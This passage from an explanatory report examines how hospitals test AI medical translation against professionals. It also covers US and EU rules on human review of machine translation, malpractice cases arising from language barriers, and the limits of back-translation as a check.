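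Martos and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points on the five-point scale, in consultation with the hospital's language staff. In Spanish, the AI system passed two of the four measures.

| Spanish | Professional | AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.20 | 3.82 | 0.38 (0.23 to 0.53) | No |
| Adequacy | 4.70 | 4.61 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.19) | Yes |
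| Meaning | 4.54 | 4.46 | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) | No |
| Severity of errors | 4.69 | 4.66 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.14) | Yes |

The average shortfall was 0.08 for both adequacy and meaning. The AI system passed on adequacy because the interval stopped at 0.19, and failed on meaning because the interval reached 0.20. A conventional test found no significant difference on either measure.

Failing a non-inferiority test doesn't prove that the AI system is worse. For Spanish, the interval for meaning includes zero, so the system may have conveyed meaning as well as the professionals did. Martos and colleagues call its Spanish translations "inferior in meaning", but the data don't establish that. In the other three languages the system was clearly worse, because every interval on every measure lies entirely above 0.2.

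The pass on adequacy is fragile because the margin was only 0.01. The calculation treated the 148 sections as independent, but they came from 34 instructions, and sections of the same instruction are probably similar in difficulty. Accounting for that would probably widen the intervals. A test of averages can also miss rare but severe errors. If one of the 148 sections dropped from a perfect 5 to a 1, the average would fall by less than 0.03.

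### Spoken translation

In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of test to speech. The LingualAI app translates what a speaker says and reads the translation aloud. UTHealth Houston, a medical university in Texas, both developed the app and ran the trial. Native speakers performed three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, 33 lines in all. The app and two certified interpreters translated every line between English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recorded translations on 12 measures. The researchers did not tell them which translations came from the app, but the clinicians may have recognized its synthetic voice.

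The margin was 0.30 points on a five-point scale. The app scored below the interpreters by 0.07 for terminology, 0.13 for meaning and 0.14 for completeness, and all three intervals stayed below the margin. The app failed on the other nine measures. It scored 0.50 lower for clarity and 1.13 lower for fluency, and the clinicians were noticeably less confident in using its translations for care. Most of the remaining faults were in delivery, such as flat intonation or a misplaced pause, which even a doctor who knows no Spanish can hear.

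Whether the app passed on meaning depends on the margin. The interval reached 0.23, which is within Singh and colleagues' margin of 0.30 but beyond the 0.2 that the Seattle team used. When they tried the stricter margin on two of the three scenarios, Singh and colleagues found that only terminology passed. They had chosen 0.30 partly because bilingual clinicians thought a gap of that size would begin to affect clinical confidence without changing the literal meaning. The choice is defensible, but a supervisor who reads that a system is "non-inferior" needs to know how large a shortfall the researchers were willing to accept.

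The ratings were also rough. The clinicians' agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Unlike the Seattle graders, they had not practiced together beforehand, and only four of them rated the last scenario.

Clear, scripted lines are easier to translate than ordinary speech. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* used 14 passages that physicians had said to patients, including "um" and unfinished sentences. In early 2026, one researcher read the passages aloud to Google Translate's voice mode, which translated them into six languages. Interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. The app made clinically significant errors in 28 of its 84 translations (33.3%), and the interpreters in 4 of theirs (4.8%).

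The app had such errors in 2 of 14 passages each in Spanish and Vietnamese, 4 in Amharic, 5 in Arabic, 7 in Swahili and 8 in Burmese. One mistranslation turned the instruction "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "If you don't have a headache every morning", which could lead a patient to skip treatment on days when it was needed.

The difference between 33.3% and 4.8% is large, but the grading was weaker than in Seattle. The graders compared the original English with English back-translations, which can hide errors or introduce new ones. One researcher checked the app's passages and another checked the interpreters', so a difference in strictness could have affected the comparison. A clinician who did not know the source then judged which flagged errors mattered.

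Each language had one interpreter, and the Amharic interpreter made three of the four clinically significant errors. This interpreter also made linguistic errors in nine passages, compared with six for the app. The researchers caution that the reviewers or the back-translation may have contributed to this result. Even so, a short course and proof of fluency may not guarantee accurate interpreting.

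### Tests of language models

The Seattle hospital chose a translation engine partly out of caution, but later comparisons suggest that language models may translate better. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 heart and lung consultations in Taiwan for *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*. Eight medical interpreters graded translations of 40 exchanges on a scale of 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for the language model GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate. The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4o, because the researchers told it who was speaking and in what kind of clinic. They also left out exchanges that all the tools had translated identically, which probably made the gap look larger than it would be over a whole visit.

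Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four emergency instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors in Copilot's and Google Translate's output but none in ChatGPT-4's. That is weak evidence of safety, because the test covered only four short instructions. Li and colleagues found that traditional tools generally scored higher than language models, but they used automatic scores that mostly reward matching the wording of a reference translation, so a correct paraphrase loses points.

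Spanish has produced the best results. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated 100 randomly chosen discharge instructions from a Boston hospital. Two physicians and two certified interpreters gave average scores of 4.8 or higher on every measure and close to a perfect 5 for severity of errors. Only one translation scored low enough to trigger a review, because a grader objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", and the reviewers decided the term was an acceptable regional variant. The study did not include a human comparison, but human translations could not have scored much higher.

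Language models still translate some languages worse than professionals do. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in six languages on 20 texts from a children's hospital. The 42 graders, who included linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, did not know who or what had produced each translation. GPT-4o did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Bengali, worse in Chinese and Arabic, and worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its average score for overall quality was 2.4, compared with 3.6 for professionals.

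Brewster and colleagues also tested a third kind of producer, a professional who edits GPT-4o's draft. Graders rated the overall quality of the edited drafts as similar to that of professional translations in Arabic, Chinese and Somali, and higher in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish. However, the linguists marked the edited Somali drafts somewhat lower for adequacy and fluency. Editing took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. In Armenian, where the drafts were poor, editing saved only 1.8 minutes (11.2 compared with 13.0).

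The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025, and vendors have released others since. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and then back into English. A program scored how close the meaning was to the original, with 1 as the maximum. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954. A 2024 study found AI translation into Haitian Creole clearly worse than professional work, so this may be real progress.

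No qualified reader graded these translations. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may miss an invented dose or a "take" that has become "do not take". They also did not run a non-inferiority test, and they note that finding no significant difference between languages does not show that the languages are equivalent. When they compared the output with professional translations, using a different automatic score, the less common languages scored significantly lower (0.837 against 0.879). They suggest that this is because conventions for translating into those languages are less settled. Someone who reads both Haitian Creole and English would have to examine the translations to check that explanation.

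### Why results don't carry over

The results of published tests vary too much to rely on when choosing a system. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Chinese. In Seattle, 52% of the AI system's Chinese sections had a clinically impactful error. The two teams used different software, texts, graders and units of text, so both findings may be right. A third hospital could not use either finding to predict how well its own software would translate its own doctors' writing.

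A hospital also can't safely infer how well AI will translate a language from how widely people speak it. Researchers usually count Bengali among the languages with little digital text for training AI, yet GPT-4o did well in it. Chinese has a great deal of text, but both GPT-4o and the Seattle engine fell short in it. *Beyond translation* reports that Kong and colleagues measured accuracy in Russian of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and that the likely cause of the errors was the doctors' long, complicated sentences. Brewster and colleagues conclude that it is hard to make general claims about safety without validating each language individually.

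A combined score for several languages doesn't meet that standard. For *ArogyaSutra* (2026), a project on medical reasoning in Indian languages, medical practitioners who knew the languages graded a fifth of the translated test questions and gave an average of 4.27 out of 5. That average covers seven languages, so the translations into one language could be much worse than the rest without lowering it much.

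The kind of text matters too. Anyaegbuna and colleagues found that cancer leaflets had an average similarity score of 0.984, compared with 0.919 for vaccine information sheets. Carreras Tartak and colleagues mention further problems with discharge instructions typed by a busy doctor, such as typing and dictation errors, missing information and needlessly complicated terms. Good results on leaflets therefore don't show that a system can translate discharge instructions well. Similarly, results from scripted speech, which the LingualAI trial used, may not hold for hesitant, rambling explanations like those in the Google Translate study.

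Another weakness of testing on published leaflets is that a language model's training data may include both the English leaflet and its official translation, in which case the model could reproduce the translation from memory. Anyaegbuna and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the sentences. Most scores did not change significantly, but Claude Opus 4.5's Tagalog scores fell by 6%, which may indicate some memorization. A hospital's private discharge instructions, with names removed, are much less likely to have been in the training data.

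The test also has to use the exact model that staff will use. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared models' answers to clinical questions in English and Hausa, a West African language. All six models were competent in English, but in Hausa a leading model performed well while the smaller ones that clinics with few resources can run did not. The study tested medical answers, not translation, and covered only one language pair and 128 responses. Still, a clinic that will run a small model should follow the paper's advice and test that model in the language its patients speak.

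### What the patient would otherwise get

AI translation should be compared with professional translation when a professional is available in time. Martos and colleagues report that a written translation can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more often takes several days. By then the patient has gone home, usually with a page in English.

If a hospital bans AI translation, some families will use it anyway, on their own phones, with a tool that nobody at the hospital has tested. *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* (Tse, Squires and colleagues, 2026) found that Spanish-speaking caregivers of children with chronic conditions commonly relied on translation software, children or other relatives to read medical information online.

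Receiving no written translation can also be dangerous. Medical Xpress (2019) reported an example from Elaine Khoong, who had tested Google Translate on discharge instructions. A patient with a neck injury left the emergency department with a protective collar but did not understand that it had to be worn. The patient later came back with the collar and the English instructions, and asked what the instructions meant. Khoong argued that such patients would be worse off with no written translation than with an imperfect one. Khoong's team also recommended giving patients the English version along with the translation, so that a relative who reads English could compare the two.

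The case for AI is therefore strong in some situations. For written instructions in Spanish, two language models and a translation engine have come close to professional quality or received near-perfect grades. A hospital that has confirmed such results on its own documents would do patients a disservice by withholding the translation if they would realistically get only an English page otherwise. For spoken conversation, Singh and colleagues estimate that ten minutes through LingualAI costs three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by telephone or video. At that price, a clinic could offer some help in exchanges for which it would never have called an interpreter.

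The argument is weaker where the error rate is high. The patient with the collar asked for help because the English page was clearly unreadable to them, but a patient given a fluent, wrong translation might not ask. In Seattle, 33 of the 34 Somali instructions from the AI system contained a clinically impactful error. Having a Somali interpreter explain the English instructions by telephone would probably be safer than handing out those translations.

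The trials compare AI with professionals or other software, but not with the relatives many patients would otherwise depend on. The error rate of the untrained interpreters in the California clinic isn't comparable to the 33.3% for Google Translate's voice mode, because the researchers graded different units of speech by different rules. A trial in which an app and patients' relatives interpreted the same conversations would be more useful to many clinics than another comparison with certified interpreters.

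### When the vendor changes the model

An interpreter who passes an examination will have much the same skills next month, but a translation service that passes a test may not perform the same way, because the vendor can replace the model overnight without changing the service's name or screen. Martos and colleagues state that their results apply only to the model they tested.

New versions of a translation engine are often better, but changes meant to improve it do not always work. Before the main test in Seattle, the hospital tried to improve its engine by supplying professionally translated documents, 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff then compared the original and adapted versions without knowing which was which. Only the Vietnamese version had improved, so the hospital kept the original engine for Spanish and Chinese. The vendor did not offer this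 kind of adaptation for Somali, the language in which the engine most needed improvement.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) describes choosing a translation system for a multilingual medical dataset. Medical experts graded translations from several systems and rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet best. The team later switched to the newer Claude 4.0 Sonnet and reported better quality and consistency, but the expert grades applied to the older model. A hospital should treat such an upgrade as a new producer that has to pass the test before its translations reach patients.

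Hospitals can make retesting manageable by controlling when the model changes. Carreras Tartak and colleagues recommend that institutions run a language model directly instead of relying on a public chat service, because patient care needs reproducible results. A hospital that controls the version can keep a fixed set of its own instructions, with professional translations and a grading guide, and have qualified readers grade a new model's output on it before switching. It should add new instructions to the set from time to time, because doctors' writing also changes. Martos and colleagues warn that a system's quality can decline when the texts it receives become less like those it was trained on, even if the vendor changes nothing, and they call for continued oversight once a system is in use.

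Published studies appear too late to serve this purpose. Wu and colleagues used versions from September 2024 and published in April 2026. Brewster and colleagues also say that research in general is too slow, and they propose shared test sets and standard quality measures to speed it up.

Poor test results go out of date, just as good ones do. Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) described the study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate matched professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but not in Haitian Creole. Given the newer models' scores in that language, a hospital that ruled out AI for its Haitian patients in 2024 has good reason to test it again, this time with graders who read Haitian Creole.

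## Which translations must go to a qualified reader, and who answers for errors

Even a producer that has passed its tests can get a page wrong, and no hospital has enough translators to review every page, so someone has to decide which translations need review. In the United States, a federal rule partly determines which ones do.

### The US rule on machine translation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination, including by national origin, in health programs that receive federal money. The national-origin ban is the legal basis for duties toward patients with limited English. The National Health Law Program (2025), a legal advocacy group, says the law covers virtually every organization in the health care system. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the regulations, and the May 2024 version was the first to address machine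 translation.

Under the current text, which appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of these conditions holds:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

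All three depend on the original text and how the patient will use it. An English-speaking doctor can therefore decide, without reading the translation, whether a discharge instruction needs review.

The reviewer must be a qualified translator as defined in eCFR's *Definitions*, meaning someone who has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can translate accurately and impartially, and follows professional ethics. The definition doesn't mention a certificate or a minimum number of training hours, so each hospital chooses its own test. An employee's own claim to speak the language is not enough, according to HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organizations. An interpreter doesn't automatically qualify either, because the standard for interpreters concerns speech. The pediatrician who hoped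 an interpreter would "vouch" for a Google Translate printout would have met the rule only if that interpreter had also shown skill in writing.

A separate, stricter sentence in the regulation requires hospitals to use a qualified translator whenever the law obliges them to provide a written translation. In the Federal Register (2024), HHS said that this duty applies to both human and machine translation, and that the three conditions for review are a minimum. Yet HHS also accepted that some machine translations need no review, and recommended warning patients that these may contain errors. These positions are compatible if hospitals use unreviewed machine translations only for texts they have no duty to translate, but HHS did not list any such texts.

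### Live AI interpreting

The regulation defines machine translation as automated translation that is "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. In 2024, HHS wrote that the definition covers speech as well as writing. It clearly covers an app that transcribes the doctor's words, translates the text and reads it aloud, but it might not cover a system that translates speech without first converting it to text. Falling outside the definition would not help a hospital much, because it must still offer a qualified interpreter whenever the law requires interpreting, though the patient may decline.

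In an emergency, HHS allows staff to use machine translation before a qualified translator has checked it. Its example is a medical technician who has to treat someone urgently and has no other way to communicate. The technician may reasonably use translation software while a colleague looks for an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the output as soon as practicable. This allowance appears only in HHS's explanations. The regulation makes emergency exceptions for untrained adults and children who interpret, but none for software, and the 2024 letter states that it does not bind the public.

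A spoken translation can be checked later only if the app kept a recording or transcript. Even a late check can prevent harm, for instance by correcting a mistranslated drug allergy before the hospital gives the next dose.

### The rule's status in late 2026

In March 2025, President Trump declared English the official language of the United States, and the Justice Department then issued new guidance on language services. NILC's *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights Law* (2025), a commentary from an immigrants' rights organization, argues that civil rights duties remain in force. The Section 1557 regulation supports that view, since its text still required human review on July 20, 2026.

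In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination, on which the language duties depend.

A July 2026 change to the Title VI regulations could matter more in the long run. HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, an older civil rights law, so it no longer treats a policy as a violation merely because of its discriminatory effect. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of aging services, reported that the change took effect immediately and without public comment. The change did not alter the sentence on machine translation. But a hospital that hands out bad translations seldom intends to discriminate, so opponents could try to use the same reasoning against the Section 1557 duties.

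### Four documents

The three conditions are easy to apply to some documents and difficult to apply to others.

| Document | Conditions that apply | A reasonable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Perhaps access, because a wrong date can mean a missed visit | A translator approves a template once, and software fills in the date, time and place. |
| Medication schedule | Accuracy, and usually technical language | A translator reviews every schedule before the patient gets it. |
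| Consent form | All three | A translator prepares or fully reviews the form, and an interpreter takes part in the discussion. |
| Portal message | Depends on what the message contains | Staff send anything about symptoms, results or treatment for review. |

Even a simple appointment reminder must give the patient the right day. An approved template prevents most errors because only the names and numbers change. The approval doesn't cover anything a clerk types underneath, such as "nothing to eat after midnight". That is a medical instruction, and a patient who misunderstands it may have to postpone an operation.

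Medication schedules and consent forms clearly need a qualified reader. A translation that changes "every six hours" to "every four" can cause an overdose, and a patient who signs a form that misstates the risks has not given informed consent. The hospital also needs an interpreter, even if a qualified reader has reviewed the consent form, because the patient will have questions.

Portal messages, which patients and clinicians exchange through a hospital's website or app, are the hardest to classify. The same doctor can use the same system to send "See you on Thursday" and "Your potassium is high, so stop the new tablets." The rule requires hospitals to review some messages, but reviewing all of them would delay many trivial ones by hours or days. Staff therefore have to sort messages by content, and software can do some of the sorting.

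Replies from patients are harder still. A doctor who cannot read Vietnamese cannot tell whether a patient's message in Vietnamese contains technical or non-literal language, and will learn that it concerns chest pain only if the software translates "chest pain" correctly. A hospital would therefore do better to have bilingual staff look at the original of each incoming message than to let the doctor judge from the translation.

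Doctors can also misjudge their own English. The doctor in the epilepsy case may not have thought of a clonazepam "bridge" as non-literal language, because doctors use the word every day. Plain sentences can be mistranslated too. One commenter on the draft rule pointed to a state health department's website that said the COVID-19 vaccine "is not required". The Spanish version said it was not necessary. The English sentence was short and had no technical terms, so a supervisor who looked only for complicated language would have let the translation through.

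### What the rule leaves to the supervisor

HHS has not defined "critical", "essential" or "complex", and has not set a standard for the review itself, so a two-minute skim of a page and a sentence-by-sentence comparison may both count as review. When HHS investigates a complaint, it gives substantial weight to how important the communication is to the patient. It also considers other factors, including how effective the hospital's written procedures are. HHS has acknowledged that location and time can matter, in response to a comment about a small rural provider looking for an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday.

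The conditions also don't depend on how well the software translates. The same discharge instruction needs review in Spanish and in Somali, although Martos and colleagues found serious errors far more often in one system's Somali than in its Spanish. A uniform rule is simple, and it prevents a hospital from using a flattering test result to avoid review. But it doesn't help a hospital decide which of two documents its only available translator should review first. The supervisor should use test results for that decision and send the Somali document first.

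The most serious objection to mandatory review is that patients may have no translation while they wait for review. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, raises this objection to similar federal rules for government agencies. It argues that blanket rules keep agencies from weighing the risks of AI translation against the risk of providing no translation.

The objection is reasonable when a patient is ready to go home at two in the morning and no translator is available. But the hospital can often have an interpreter explain the English instructions by telephone, then send a reviewed translation the next day. If it cannot reach an interpreter either, a clearly marked machine translation may be the least bad option, provided the system has done well in tests in that language.

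### The European requirement to interpret the output

Section 1557 sets conditions for the text, while Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns what the human overseer is able to do. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

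Most hospital translation tools probably fall outside these requirements. The Act's high-risk category covers listed uses, such as decisions about asylum or employment, and AI in certain regulated products, including some medical devices. General translation isn't a listed use, and the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can be exempt from the category. Article 14 is still a useful standard for a doctor's situation, because it describes what an overseer needs to do more than sign off on the output.

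If interpreting an output means understanding its content, a doctor who knows no Chinese cannot oversee a Chinese translation, however well the developer has designed the software. Article 14 can also be read more loosely, because it refers to the interpretation tools available to the overseer. A back-translation or a confidence score might count as such a tool, but the doctor would then be interpreting the tool's output, which can look fine when the translation is wrong.

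The stricter reading fits the rest of Article 14 better. A doctor who cannot read a translation can always withhold it, but has no particular reason to withhold this one. The Act allows more than one overseer, so a hospital could have a translator judge the text while the doctor decides whether the patient needs it now and what to do if the translator finds a problem.

None of this applies yet. An amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

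### What went wrong in cases of harm

The best-known case of harm from a misunderstood word involved no software. In January 1980, Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old in Florida, collapsed and soon fell into a coma. The people with him used the Spanish word "intoxicado", which Cubans apply to someone who is ill from something they ate or drank. The English speakers treating him took it to mean "intoxicated", and the hospital treated him for a drug overdose. Doctors took more than a day to discover that he was bleeding inside his skull, and he was left quadriplegic. A 1984 article in *Medical Economics* put the malpractice settlement at $71 million.

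Published accounts differ on who first misunderstood the word. Flores (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2006) attributes the mistake to the paramedics, while Gail Price-Wise (*Health Affairs*, 2008) focuses on the emergency doctor. Price-Wise also reports that nobody called a professional interpreter because the doctor and the family believed they understood each other.

That belief made the error hard to catch. "Intoxicado" sounds like an English word and plausibly explained a teenager's coma, so the staff had no obvious reason to question it. In 2024, HHS gave a related warning that a Spanish word can mean different things to people from Puerto Rico and Mexico. Under today's regulation, staff could rely on a relative during such an emergency, but only until a qualified interpreter arrived. The interpreter would then have to confirm or supplement what the relative had said. A simple question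 such as "What do you think made him ill?" might have exposed the mistake.

*The High Costs of Language Barriers in Medical Malpractice* (2010), by Kelvin Quan and Jessica Lynch, reviewed claims against doctors and hospitals that one insurer had covered in four states. Of 1,373 claims from 2005 to 2009, it identified 35 (2.5%) in which a language barrier appeared to have played a part. The insurer paid about $2.3 million in damages and settlements for these 35 claims and $2.8 million in legal fees.

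In 32 of the 35 cases, the provider had not used a competent interpreter. In twelve, the provider had not translated important documents, such as consent forms or discharge instructions. In one case, a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl died after a reaction to a drug. The staff had relied on the girl and her 16-year-old brother to interpret for their parents.

The 2.5% figure is a poor measure of how much harm language barriers cause because it covers one insurer and only patients who sued. Patients who never learn that a translation was wrong will not file a claim, and people with limited English may find it harder to get a lawyer. The review is better evidence of what kind of failure leads to a claim. In most of these cases, the provider could have known at the time that the procedure was inadequate, just as a doctor who speaks no Vietnamese can see that a sick child should not be interpreting.

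### Blaming someone who could not have caught the error

Requiring human oversight can make an organization look careful without making its output safer. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm by lending legitimacy to flawed systems and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people operating them.

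Madeleine Clare Elish describes the same shift in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated that the system had signaled a valve to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Many people blamed the operators, although the control panel had given them misleading information.

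A doctor who signs off on a Chinese translation they cannot read is in a worse position than those operators, who could at least read their instruments. If the hospital's policy is that "a clinician must approve all AI translations", the doctor's approval puts their name on the record without making the Chinese any more accurate. This risk led the kidney specialist interviewed in 2022 to prefer an interpreter in complex cases.

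One reply is that a supervisor can fairly answer for the choice of procedure, though not for each word. The doctor could not have known that the software had mistranslated a blood thinner as soybeans. But the doctor could have known that the instruction concerned a dangerous drug, that the rule required a review and that a translator was available. It is fair to blame the doctor for skipping the review, but not if the doctor followed a sound procedure and the translator missed the error. Malpractice claims like those Quan and Lynch reviewed already depend largely on such choices.

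The reply works only if the supervisor had a real choice. If a hospital gives a night-shift doctor a translation button and no translator, the hospital's managers, not the doctor, chose the procedure and should answer for it. Section 1557 supports this view because it places its duties on the organization. Green would go further and require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. For a hospital, that would mean testing whether reviewers catch errors before relying on their review.

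To assign responsibility in this way after something goes wrong, a hospital would need records that most approval forms don't capture:

- **The decision to review or not.** This should include who made it, when, and which of the rule's conditions they considered. A short reason is more useful than a ticked box.
- **The text at each stage.** The hospital should keep the original, the software's draft, the reviewer's corrections and the version the patient received, along with the name and version of the software. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the software made the error or the reviewer introduced it.
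- **The reviewer's qualifications and time.** A record that one translator approved 80 pages in an hour would shift attention from the translator to whoever set the workload.
- **The evidence for using the software.** Advice to government agencies in FedScoop, a news site about government technology, recommends having qualified evaluators test translation systems on an agency's own documents, both before and after adoption. The results show what managers knew about the system in each language when they approved it.
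- **Requests that failed.** If a doctor asked for a translator and none was available, the record should show it, together with what the patient received instead and any warning that came with it.

Hospitals have the least incentive to keep the last item, because it documents their own shortages. It is also the doctor's best protection, because a file with only the doctor's signature would suggest that the doctor alone decided to use the translation. Hospitals would also have to keep these records for years, because malpractice claims can arrive long after a visit. The AI Act's minimum for keeping the automatic logs of high-risk systems is only six months.

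## Checking a translation by translating it back

When no qualified reader is available, the doctor can have the translation turned back into English and compare the result with the original. This check, called back-translation, appeals to supervisors because it gives them something they can read.

Back-translation can catch serious errors. If someone had faithfully back-translated the Chinese instruction in which Coumadin became soybeans, any English-speaking doctor would have seen the problem. *Quality assurance in medical translation* (Karwacka, 2014) describes a case in Germany where the original label on part of an artificial knee read "non-modular cemented", meaning that surgeons should fix it with bone cement, but the translation said it was for use without cement. The mistake harmed 47 patients and went unnoticed for more than a year. Back-translating the label could have exposed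 it.

But back-translation can also make a wrong translation look right. How often that happens depends largely on who or what translates the text back.

### From questionnaires to translation apps

Psychologists popularized the method because they wanted to ask people in different countries the same questions. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) did the most to spread it, although others had used it before. For a survey in Laos published in 1963, a researcher could find nobody able to translate from English into Lao, and so used Thai as an intermediate language in both directions.

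Brislin worked with 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam, who between them spoke ten languages. To translate a questionnaire, they followed roughly these steps:

1. One bilingual person translates the original.
2. A second bilingual person, who has not seen the original, translates the result back.
3. Someone who reads the original language compares the two versions and marks differences in meaning.
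4. The researcher and the translators discuss the differences and correct the translation. If a phrase will not translate well, they change the original.
5. New translators repeat the process until no differences in meaning remain.

A single personality questionnaire went through three rounds with six translators and took more than 200 hours of work.

Medical researchers adopted the method, and Karwacka reports that ethics committees and regulators in several countries require it for clinical trials. In one elaborate version, two people translate the original separately and reconcile their versions, and then two others translate the result back. But Ozolins, Hale and colleagues found in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research* that health researchers often adopt back-translation uncritically and fail to document how they did it.

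Translation apps have reduced the procedure to one click. Agrawal, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Estimation via Backtranslation at the WMT 2022 Quality Estimation Task*, note that ordinary users often rely on back-translation for languages they don't know, and that it takes little effort now that one model can translate in either direction. The one-click version drops most of Brislin's safeguards. The same system often does both translations, and there is no second translator to ask about a difference. A doctor who sees a problem can reword the English and try again, or withhold the translation, but cannot correct the Chinese.

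### Choosing the back-translator and the reader

The back-translator should be independent of the first translator. Brislin explained that two translators may both pair words that are not equivalent, such as the Spanish "amigo" and the English "friend". If they do, the English comes back unchanged and nobody notices the difference in meaning. This is more likely when one system translates in both directions.

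The back-translator also should not have seen the original, because someone who knows what a sentence ought to say may read that meaning into a poor translation. A doctor using a chatbot can easily break this rule by asking for a Chinese translation and then asking the model to translate it back in the same conversation, where it still has the original. Pasting the Chinese into a new conversation, or preferably into another company's product, avoids this.

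Back-translators also need to be told not to improve the text. A good translator normally smooths out awkward or illogical sentences, which here would hide errors in the translation being checked. In *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, Behr and Hanke (2019) planned an experiment on the method and specified that back-translators should make no improvements.

A human back-translator knows both languages and so may be a qualified reader. A hospital that can reach such a person will usually learn more by asking them to compare the translation directly with the English. They can also comment on things a back-translation may not show. Karwacka mentions a Spanish health survey whose back-translator warned that people would understand the questions but find the wording clumsy, if not funny.

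The supervisor can do the comparison, but readers often disagree about what they see. Brislin and a second reader compared 90 back-translated essays with the originals. The errors both marked were only 51% to 64% of those marked by whichever reader found more, depending on the topic and difficulty. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, found similar inconsistency in a large European survey, where additional people who repeated the official comparison did not flag the same problems.

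The reader also has to decide what counts as a mismatch. Even two good human translators will rarely reproduce the original word for word, so the reader should look for changes in meaning. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, did this with aircraft maintenance manuals that translators had put into Vietnamese and back. They divided the text into phrases of eight or nine words and marked any change in meaning. In one phrase, a test in the "flight station" had become a test "while in flight".

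They didn't grade how dangerous each error was, but a doctor with two minutes to spare has to set priorities. It makes sense to ignore style and check the drug names, doses and times, every "not" and "must", and every condition, such as "if you have a fever".

### False alarms and hidden errors

Either translation step can go wrong. A faulty back-translation can make a correct translation look wrong, which gives the doctor a false alarm. A back-translation can also restore the original meaning after the first translation got it wrong, which hides the error from the doctor.

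The table gives examples of both. The German ones come from Behr's study of the European survey. The others come from *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005), which used the early translation website Babelfish.

| Original English | Back-translation | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| "campaigning", as charities do | "election campaigning" | A real error came to light, because the German word was *Wahlkampf*, an election campaign. |
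| "downhearted and depressed" | "low and depressed" | An error stayed hidden. The German *depressiv* suggests an illness more than a mood. |
| "a club, society or an association" | "an association, a collective or a federation" | It was a false alarm, and the German was acceptable. |
| "tit for tat" | "tit for tat" | An error stayed hidden, because the Portuguese was meaningless. |
| "Select this link to look at our home page" | "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page" | It was a false alarm, and the Italian was acceptable. |

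Behr also compared the survey's back-translation results with checks by native speakers who read the translations themselves. Back-translation found some problems, but it also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

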